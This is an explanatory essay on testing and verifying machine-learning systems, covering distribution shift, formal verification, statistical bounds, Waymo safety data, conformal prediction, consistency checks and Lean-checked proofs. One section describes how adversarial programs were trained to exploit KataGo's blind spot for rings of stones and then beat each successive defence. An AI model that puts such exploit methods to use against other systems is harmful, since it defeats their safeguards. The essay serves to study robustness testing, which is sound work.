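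The four systems still needed very different thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases. One had to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many cases or send its staff far too many alerts. Even with the right thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Two features of the test may have made the program look more accurate than it was. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. They also counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order them, which makes the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version came in, so this effect was probably not large.

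### Networks with equal scores

Suppose in the clinic's old scans, the scanner's mark and a faint sign of disease almost always occur together. A network that relies on the sign and one that relies on the mark will get almost the same score on any test set from those scans. At a hospital whose scanner leaves no mark, only the network that relies on the sign will work. Researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and the test score do not determine which network the developer gets.

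Whether a network fails on a new kind of case can depend on chance alone. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained several networks to grade photographs of the retina and varied only the random numbers used in training. The networks' scores were almost the same on photographs from familiar types of camera, but differed much more on photographs from a type that was missing from the training data. To allow for such differences, DeGrave's team audited hundreds of variants of their COVID-19 network. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* quotes one of the researchers as saying that one set of instructions can produce a whole range of models.

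An audit of one network therefore doesn't cover the next one the same team trains the same way. A developer that retrains its network every year needs to repeat the tests every year. The developer can also use the variation between networks by training ten and keeping the one that does best on photographs from an unfamiliar camera. But because it used those photographs to choose the network, it then needs a further camera to estimate fairly how the network will do on new equipment.

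### Storms stronger than any in training

Some important cases are missing from every test set because they have never happened. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, but forecasters need to know what these models will do when a storm is stronger than any on record.

In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They removed every tropical cyclone of category 3 or above from the training data of a model called FourCastNet, retrained it, and tested it on category 5 storms, the strongest kind. The retrained model was about as accurate on global weather overall as a version trained on all the data, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast category 5 storms accurately. When the researchers removed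 strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some of its skill at forecasting them there, so it could apply what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

*Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It compares several AI models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast, with a leading forecasting model that solves the equations of physics. The AI models had done better on various standard tests, but they made larger errors on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and their errors on record temperatures grew the further an event went beyond the old record. A likely reason is that the equations still apply to unprecedented weather, whereas a network's training data contains no examples of it that could correct the network's errors. The AI models in both studies date from 2022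 and 2023, so newer ones may do better.

### Editing the question

An edit that doesn't change the meaning of a case shouldn't change the answer. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Medium is the Message* by adding typing errors, extra spaces or dramatic language to patients' messages, or changing the patient's gender. These edits made the language models in the study roughly 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home.

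Other edits should change the answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 68 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", which then became correct. They tested six models, all since replaced by newer ones. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for the most robust, DeepSeek-R1, and by about 38 for the least robust, Llama 3.3. This suggests that the models had partly been recognising familiar answers, but the edited questions are also harder, because a model has to rule out every other option instead of spotting the right one.

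Similar tests have exposed a problem in typed decision models. A company sends such a model a case, a question and a list of options, and it returns a probability for each option without generating any text. Each option has a short name, such as "escalate", and a definition that states the rule, for example that the customer is on a certain plan and wants a refund. The first such product, Jev, came out in September 2026, and other developers released open versions within days.

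Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, tested four open models, three called LAYA and one called VON, but not Jev itself. They generated artificial support tickets for which the rule appeared only in the definitions, so that guessing would be right half the time. One LAYA model was right about 74.2% of them when the options were called "escalate" and "hold", and about 89.3% when they were called A and B, so the meaningful names had made its decisions worse.

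On ordinary classification tasks, where the names do describe the answers, deleting every definition barely changed the same model's accuracy (84.9% with definitions, 85.6% without). When the researchers swapped the names but kept each definition with its correct class, accuracy fell to 13.6%, so the model was following the names. With the right names, correct answers usually had higher confidence than wrong ones, but with the swapped names, wrong answers usually had higher confidence, so confidence was not a reliable way to detect the errors.

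VON gave identical probabilities whatever the options were called, because its software never passes the names to the network. When the researchers changed LAYA's software to leave out the names, the probabilities from all three LAYA models no longer depended on them either. When they added the names to VON's input, its accuracy with swapped names fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. Neither change altered the networks' parameters, so the problem came from how the software wrote out the question. However, leaving out the names reduced the LAYA model's accuracy on the ordinary tasks to 80.7%.

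VON failed a different test, which put "Is it false that" in front of yes-or-no questions. This should reverse the answer, but the probabilities that all four models gave hardly changed, and VON's accuracy on such questions dropped from 73.8% to 26.3%. A model that passes one test of this kind can still fail another, so developers need to try many different edits.

These tests are easy to run because nobody needs to know the right answer. A company can send the same question twice with different option names, and if the probabilities differ, the names are affecting the decision. For some networks, researchers can also prove that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the answer, but rewording a question or swapping a marker is usually too large a change for such a proof to cover.

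### Opponents who look for weaknesses

A bank's applicants might try to fool its network, unlike a clinic's patients. If one applicant discovers which entries on the form raise her score, she can use them and tell others. The network's average performance on past applicants is then a poor guide to its performance on future ones. Go offers the clearest evidence of how badly a network can fail when people look for its weaknesses, because Go programs are far stronger than people and researchers can play as many games against them as they like.

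*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a leading open-source program that learned mainly from self-play. The researchers trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It learned to get KataGo to form a ring of stones, which it could then surround and capture because KataGo did not detect the danger in time.

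The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, and it could still win when KataGo searched 10 million. The attacker was not a strong player in general, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs beat such attackers easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

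KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. That worked against the original attacker, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers. One used a variation on the ring and won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. Another got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, after which a rule against repeating positions stopped KataGo from recapturing in time. This attacker took 6% as much computation to train as KataGo, and won 91% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. After the developers added these positions to the training too, another ring attack won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

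Tseng and colleagues also tried their own defences. They trained KataGo over nine rounds, in each of which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. With enough search, the final version beat nearly all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the final version, won 81% of its games against it at 512 positions per move. To test whether the network design caused the weakness, the researchers also built a Go program around a different type of network, but ring attacks beat that too. They now suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself gets little practice in positions that neither side would normally create.

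The defences made attacks harder, especially when the program searched deeply. But the variations of the attack that defeated these defences look trivial to people, who can teach a novice to defend against all of them. Each time, KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on without learning the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured. The tests covered versions only up to May 2024, so they do not show how well later versions would resist such attacks.

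## Proving or measuring how reliable it is

A search may find no failures because there are none or because people looked in the wrong places. Mathematical proof and statistics can both give firmer assurance. A proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tried, but it requires the network's parameters and an exact statement of what the network must do. Statistical inference requires neither. Testers count the failures in a set of trials and calculate how high the true failure rate could be. But the trials must be independent and resemble future cases, and testers must be able to tell when the network has failed.

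### A proof for a very small network

Take a network with one input *x*, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit computes *h* = max(0, 2*x* − 1), the output is 1.5 − *h*, and the procedure acts if the output is positive. Suppose *x* comes from a sensor that reads 1.0 but could be off by 0.1 either way. Testing 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 gives outputs of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which are all positive, but leaves infinitely many values in between untested.

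A proof covers every value of *x* between 0.9 and 1.1. For these values, 2*x* − 1 is between 0.8 and 1.2. Since this range is above zero, *h* has the same limits. The output is then between 0.3 and 0.7, so no sensor error of this size can change the decision.

Carrying limits forward this way is fast, but the limits can be too wide. Suppose the network has a second hidden unit, max(0, 2*x* − 1.2), and the output is the first unit minus the second. Over the same range, the first unit is between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second is between 0.6 and 1.0, so the method gives limits of −0.2 and 0.6 for the output. The output is actually always 0.2, because both units rise at the same rate, but the method treats them as if they varied independently. Splitting the range of *x* into four equal pieces narrows the limits to 0.1 and 0.3 in each piece, which is enough to prove that the output is positive. A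 tool can therefore fail to prove a property that is true.

An exact method looks for a counterexample instead. For the one-unit network, this would be an *x* between 0.9 and 1.1 with an output of zero or less, which requires *h* to be at least 1.5. If the unit is on, *h* = 2*x* − 1, so *x* would have to be at least 1.25, which is out of range. If the unit is off, *h* is 0, which is too small. So no counterexample exists.

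Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve well. The difficulty is the number of on/off combinations, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program of the same name that avoids most of these combinations. The program extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. It starts with trial values that may break some of the rules. For example, a unit may receive −3 and pass on 2 when it should pass on 0. The program repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the limits on each unit's value. Once it had split about 10% of the units, these limits often determined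 whether each of the others was on or off.

The researchers tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier certification methods had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out bad advice in situations that fell between them.

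Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. Two of them forbid "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks it checked. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this one for 41 of 45 networks, in about 2.7 hours each on average, and ran out of time on the other four.

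Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated option in similar conditions. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it settled. The researchers report that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The counterexamples were real, but only people could judge that the property was badly chosen and the networks were not dangerous.

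Reluplex is still slow in the worst case. Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. They used rounded arithmetic because calculating with exact fractions is usually at least ten times slower. They added checks on the rounding error but acknowledged that these did not guarantee a correct result.

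### What current tools can prove

An annual competition has compared tools of this kind since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. For each question, a tool gets a network and a property, and must prove the property or produce a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines limits like those in the small example with splitting, and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

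| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu question within the limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. Some of these properties allowed only one pixel to change, and a narrow range of inputs leaves fewer units that could be either on or off. The two vision transformers are much smaller than VGG-16 because their designers shrank them to make proofs feasible, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. But their layers multiply values together and use curved functions, which are harder to bound, and their question set left out questions that a simple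 method could prove.

Making a network easier to check can make it less accurate. One set of classifiers was trained so that small changes to an image would provably not alter the answer. For changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, the one with the most provable answers classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would be classified correctly despite any such change. For changes of up to 8 steps, the corresponding network classified 57.2% correctly, and the proven share was 35.5%.

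The tools make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one. One set of questions exposed some of these errors because its makers had deliberately hidden counterexamples in it. Without such checks, mistakes can go unnoticed, because the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

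ACT, which came tenth overall, claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but ACT gave ten incorrect results on other sets. The makers of the transformer set had already removed the questions for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal faulty tools. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that others can check.

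Rounding remains a problem too. Many tools analyze networks using exact numbers, but the networks people run use rounded ones. Near the boundary between two decisions, different software can give different answers for the same input.

### Properties that nobody can write down

A proof applies only to the property as stated. The ACAS Xu proofs assume that the aircraft's sensors are right about the other aircraft, and they cover the advice at a single moment. They don't prove that the two aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on how both move afterwards.

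Language is harder to describe exactly than aircraft positions. The competition included two small networks that classify sentences, one of which recognises when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot. Its answer should stay the same when a person rewords the question. To test this, the designers turned each sentence and its rewordings into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around those lists. The tools then had to prove that every point in the box gets the same answer. The best tools proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording the designers did not think of may fall outside it.

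Nobody has a formal definition of a correct diagnosis. It would have to specify, for every possible scan, whether the patient is ill, and a formula that could do this would make the network unnecessary. A clinic can prove narrower properties, for example that changing every pixel of a given scan by one brightness step doesn't alter the network's answer, but such a proof doesn't show that the answer is correct.

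Some medical knowledge can be written as a property for a tool to check. For example, a hospital could require that adding asthma to a patient's record never lowers the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. Checking this property might have revealed the pattern that Caruana's team worried about in the pneumonia networks, but only if someone had already thought to ask about asthma.

### How many clean cases are enough

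Trials can measure correct diagnosis directly, provided that the clinic eventually learns who was ill. Suppose a network handles *n* independent cases without a failure, and let *p* be its true failure rate. The chance of such a clean run is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

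*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a network handles *n* test cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 / *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 cases without a failure, the bound is about 1%, because a network with a higher failure rate would get through all 300 less than 5% of the time. Showing that a network fails less than once in a million cases takes about three million cases without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 / *n*, so the same claim would then take about 4.7 million cases.

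The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same population as the cases the network will be used on. Three million scans from 1,000 patients are much weaker evidence than scans from three million patients. If none of the patients had a metal implant, the trial doesn't measure how reliable the network is for patients who do. The bound also applies only to the network that was tested, not to a retrained version.

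### Miles on the road

In the United States, very roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles people drive. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower.

Showing a modest advantage takes far longer. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20% lower than the human rate. Over 8 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 80 deaths and the fleet about 64. Chance alone can move a count of 64 by about 16 in either direction (1.96 × √64), so the difference would be indistinguishable from chance about half the time. By the same calculation, a 5% advantage would take about 146 billion miles to detect with the same likelihood.

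In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) reached similar figures. They found that clear statistical evidence of safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions, and concluded that test driving was not a practical way to assess safety. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet quotes Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. With no deaths in 10 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 30 times the human rate.

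Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they give useful evidence sooner. The driverless taxi company Waymo publishes its own safety record, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities through June 2026. It counts crashes no matter who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
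| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine, so luck can't explain the gap. Waymo leaves crashes out of this row while it waits for a police report. Even if three of them turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%.

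Waymo compiled both its own crash count and the human benchmark, so the benchmark deserves as much scrutiny as the count. The company calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and total passenger-vehicle miles in the same areas, excluding freeways, then adjusts it for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Quartz (2026) overstates how close the comparison is by describing it as one with people driving identical routes at the same time.

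Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. Waymo must report its crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, and outsiders can download the list of reports it used and repeat the calculation.

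The benchmark is an average that includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers. A careful, sober driver in a modern car would be a harder standard, and Waymo's record doesn't show how its taxis would compare. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because human crash rates differ, so the overall figure may not carry over to a new city. Analysts cited by Quartz have pointed out that the taxis drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

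There is strong evidence that the taxis have fewer serious crashes than average drivers in these places, but the record is still too short to show that they have fewer fatal ones. Even if nobody had died in 271.3 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the national human rate. Kalra and Paddock were right about how much driving it would take, but a company that carries paying passengers can drive hundreds of millions of miles, which a test programme could not easily do. The passengers and other road users bear the risk while the company gathers the evidence.

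### Conformal prediction

A failure rate measures how often a network is wrong across many cases, but a doctor wants to know how far to trust its answer about one patient. Conformal prediction partly meets this need by replacing the single answer with a list of possible answers that contains the correct one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

Suppose a hospital has a network that gives each possible diagnosis a probability. The hospital sets aside 99 patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data. These are called calibration cases, although the method works even if the network's probabilities are badly calibrated. For each patient, the hospital notes the probability the network gave to the correct diagnosis, then sorts the 99 numbers from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 15%, the hospital lists, for each new patient, every diagnosis to which the network gives at least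 15%.

If the network gives a new patient 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure and 10% for a blood clot in the lung, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives another patient 97% for pneumonia, the list contains only pneumonia.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the probability the network gives to her correct diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 patients' probabilities. In 90 of those ranks it is at least as high as the cut-off, so the list has a 90% chance of including her correct diagnosis (ties can only raise it). This guarantee holds even for a bad network, though its lists will be long.

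The 90% is an average over new patients and over the possible sets of 99 calibration cases. A hospital has only one such set, and an unlucky set gives a cut-off that is too strict. With 99 cases, the share of future patients whose correct diagnosis is on the list will usually be between 83% and 95%. With 999 cases, it will usually be within about two percentage points of 90%.

The average can also hide a group of patients whose lists are often wrong. If 90% of patients have a common form of a disease and their lists are right 94% of the time, the lists for the other 10% could be right only 54% of the time and the average would still be 90% (0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54%). The hospital can set a separate cut-off for each group it knows about, if it has enough calibration cases from each. It still can't promise a particular patient that her list has a 90% chance of being right. A short list isn't necessarily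 safer, because the network may be confidently wrong about the patients who get one.

The guarantee fails under distribution shift, because new patients no longer come from the same distribution as the 99. Suppose the hospital buys a scanner that produces fainter images, and the network now assigns the correct diagnosis a probability below 15% for three patients in ten. The lists will then include the correct diagnosis for only 70% of patients. They may look the same as before, so the hospital may not notice the problem until it learns the true diagnoses of enough patients scanned on the new machine. It also needs those diagnoses to set a new cut-off.

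## Judging decisions that experts cannot check

Suppose a panel of experts answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A network gets 970 right, and its errors are independent of the panel's. Nobody has the true answers, so the testers score the network by how often it agrees with the panel.

| | Panel right | Panel wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 873 | 97 | 970 |
| Network wrong | 27 | 3 | 30 |
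| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The network and the panel agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. They agree on 876 cases, so the network scores 87.6%. Another network that copies all the panel's answers, including the mistakes, scores 100%, so scoring by agreement ranks it higher even though it is less accurate, at only 90%.

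If the panel is right 90% of the time, a network that never made a mistake would agree with it 90% of the time, and a network could score higher only by sharing some of the panel's mistakes. A low agreement score can still show that a network is bad. The network's accuracy can't differ from its agreement score by more than 10 points, so one that agrees 60% of the time is right at most 70% of the time. But a score of 87.6% is compatible with any accuracy from 77.6% to 97.6%, so it doesn't show whether the network is better or worse than the panel.

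The panel could look again at the 124 disagreements, much as the retina specialists did when they adjudicated their grades. The network is right in 97 of them, so a second look helps if the experts recognise a right answer when they see it. If they repeat their first answers, they will mark the network wrong all 124 times.

### Waiting for outcomes

Testers can use outcomes to settle disagreements without any experts, and they don't need an outcome for every case. If they learn the true answer in 20 randomly chosen disagreements, the network will be right in about 16. Two equally accurate judges would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

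The wait can be long, though. If a network predicts who will develop a disease within ten years, a clinic that starts using it now must wait ten years for the full results, and will probably have replaced the network by then. Some outcomes can never be observed, such as whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released.

An outcome can also be too coarse to judge individual decisions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that game results show how well a chess program plays but not which of its moves were mistakes. They also note that a prediction can influence the event it predicts. If a trusted network predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, which will make the prediction look right.

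### Catching contradictions

Some mistakes can be found without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though this check doesn't show which. The tests that swapped option names in typed decision models were simple checks of this kind.

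Fluri and colleagues first tried the idea on Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. They generated 200,000 artificial positions of this kind and compared Leela's evaluations of each position and its rotated or mirrored version, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The two evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of the positions, or about 180. In 400,000 positions from a database of games, swapping the two sides' places changed the evaluation by that much in less than 0.01% of cases.

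Other checks found mistakes in real games. A program's evaluation of a position already assumes best play, so it should hardly change after the program's own recommended move. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but the estimate fell to 0% after the move it recommended. The move allowed White to force checkmate.

When Leela searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

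The researchers also asked two OpenAI models, both since replaced, to forecast events. This table gives the share of tests in which the contradiction exceeded 0.2 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
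| Forecasts of records and running totals move only in the possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Linked probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires the chance of A times the chance of B given A to equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B. The last row is not directly comparable with the others because the researchers took the square root of the difference between these two products. A gap of only 0.04 was therefore enough to count as a violation, whereas the chances of an event and its opposite had to add up to more than 20 percentage points above or below 100%.

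Reducing one kind of contradiction did not reduce the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its failure rate on the check for opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failure rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who trains a model to pass a known set of checks therefore needs to test it with different checks.

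In law, people often disagree about the right decision, but some pairs of decisions are plainly inconsistent. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 defendants, along with better or worse versions of each. For 78 defendants (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human-rights violation. Rewording the fact that the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions, while rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its answer.

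A procedure can pass every such check and still be wrong. For example, one that refused bail to everybody would be consistent. The network that copies the panel would also pass if the panel made consistent mistakes, such as always overlooking the same faint sign of disease.

### Answers that a computer can check

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. If an answer comes with something easy to check, a checker can verify the answer without being able to find it. Mathematical proofs can work this way. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every step.

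On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written largely by a model it had not released. About 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

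Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. Many proofs may lack one, even in a field where experts are keen to read the results. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant and one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

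The share of false results also depends on how the results were selected. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Suppose OpenAI published every correct solution, along with 2% of the failed attempts because they looked convincing. About 74 of the 372 results would then be false. The screening clinic had so many false alarms for the same reason, since healthy people far outnumbered ill ones. Checking proofs in Lean avoids this problem, because a failed attempt doesn't pass however convincing it looks.

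OpenAI had set itself a stricter standard for the ten results in its earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, where its model wrote a Lean proof of every argument. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that this time, too, the company should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

A Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator wrote "odd numbers" instead of "primes", Lean would accept a proof of the new statement, which is true but trivial. A mathematician therefore still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original, though the statement may be only a few lines long when the proof is hundreds of pages.

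In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a written paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, so the result probably stands, but readers can't rely on the Lean proof to show that the paper's argument is correct. A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important.

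### Requirements that no fixed procedure can settle

Few decisions outside mathematics come with a proof, but a computer can check some of the rules they must follow. A few lines of code can check a rule like "keep the logs for 24 months", but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" requires judgment. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models can tell which requirements need judgment. To check the findings against labels that no model had produced, a human annotator sorted 53 rules from FINRA, which regulates US securities firms, and judged that a fixed procedure could settle 20 of them (38%). The exact share is uncertain because the sample was small and had only one annotator, but it is well below 100%.

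Breaking rules into single conditions makes more of their content checkable. In a set of 231 conditions from FINRA guidance and the European Union's AI Act, a language model labeled 153 (66%) as decidable by a fixed procedure. A rule is fully checkable only if all its conditions are. For example, if a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, code can compare the dates, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is material. If each condition independently has a 66% chance of being checkable, a rule with two conditions has a 44% chance of being fully checkable, and one with three has a 29% chance.

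Some rules seem easy to check mechanically but are not. For example, a credit agent, a program that handles loans, must not record a customer's consent unless the customer gave it. Checking the consent field would show only what the agent wrote there, not whether the customer consented.

Language models are unreliable at sorting the conditions. Of the 231 conditions, GPT-4o classed 41 as decidable and Llama-3.1 classed 145. Even unanimous classifications were sometimes wrong. On 73 conditions from the credit agent's rules, four models all classed the same 41 as decidable, but seven of those needed judgment.

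Rhodes then had a model write a check for each condition and accepted the check if its verdicts matched those of a language model acting as judge. Of 173 conditions, 43 passed, and 79% of these were decidable. But for 16 of these 43, the judge had given the same verdict in every case, which made it easy to match. Only 67% of the other 27 were decidable, compared with 62% of all the conditions on which the judge's verdicts varied. An estimate from so few conditions is rough, but it gives little reason to think that matching the judge identifies decidable conditions. Rhodes attributes the failure to blind spots that the judge shares with the models it is supposed to check.

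Repeating the question didn't help identify the decidable conditions, because a model can make the same unsupported judgment every time. Rhodes had a model extract the relevant facts five times for each of 20 conditions, and its answers were no more stable for the decidable conditions than for the others.

### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

When neither outcomes nor proofs are available, developers may have to train a network on labels from people who are worse at the task than the network could be. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, getting some wrong. They trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels.

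Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The supervisor is the small model, the student is the large model trained on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 60%.

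The student can beat its supervisor because it has already learned a great deal from text, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Burns and colleagues then changed the loss to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

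The results were worse on chess puzzles. Students recovered more than 40% of the gap when they were only slightly larger than their supervisors, but almost none of it when they had the smallest supervisors. Training a chain of models, each somewhat larger than the one that labeled its examples, improved the results.

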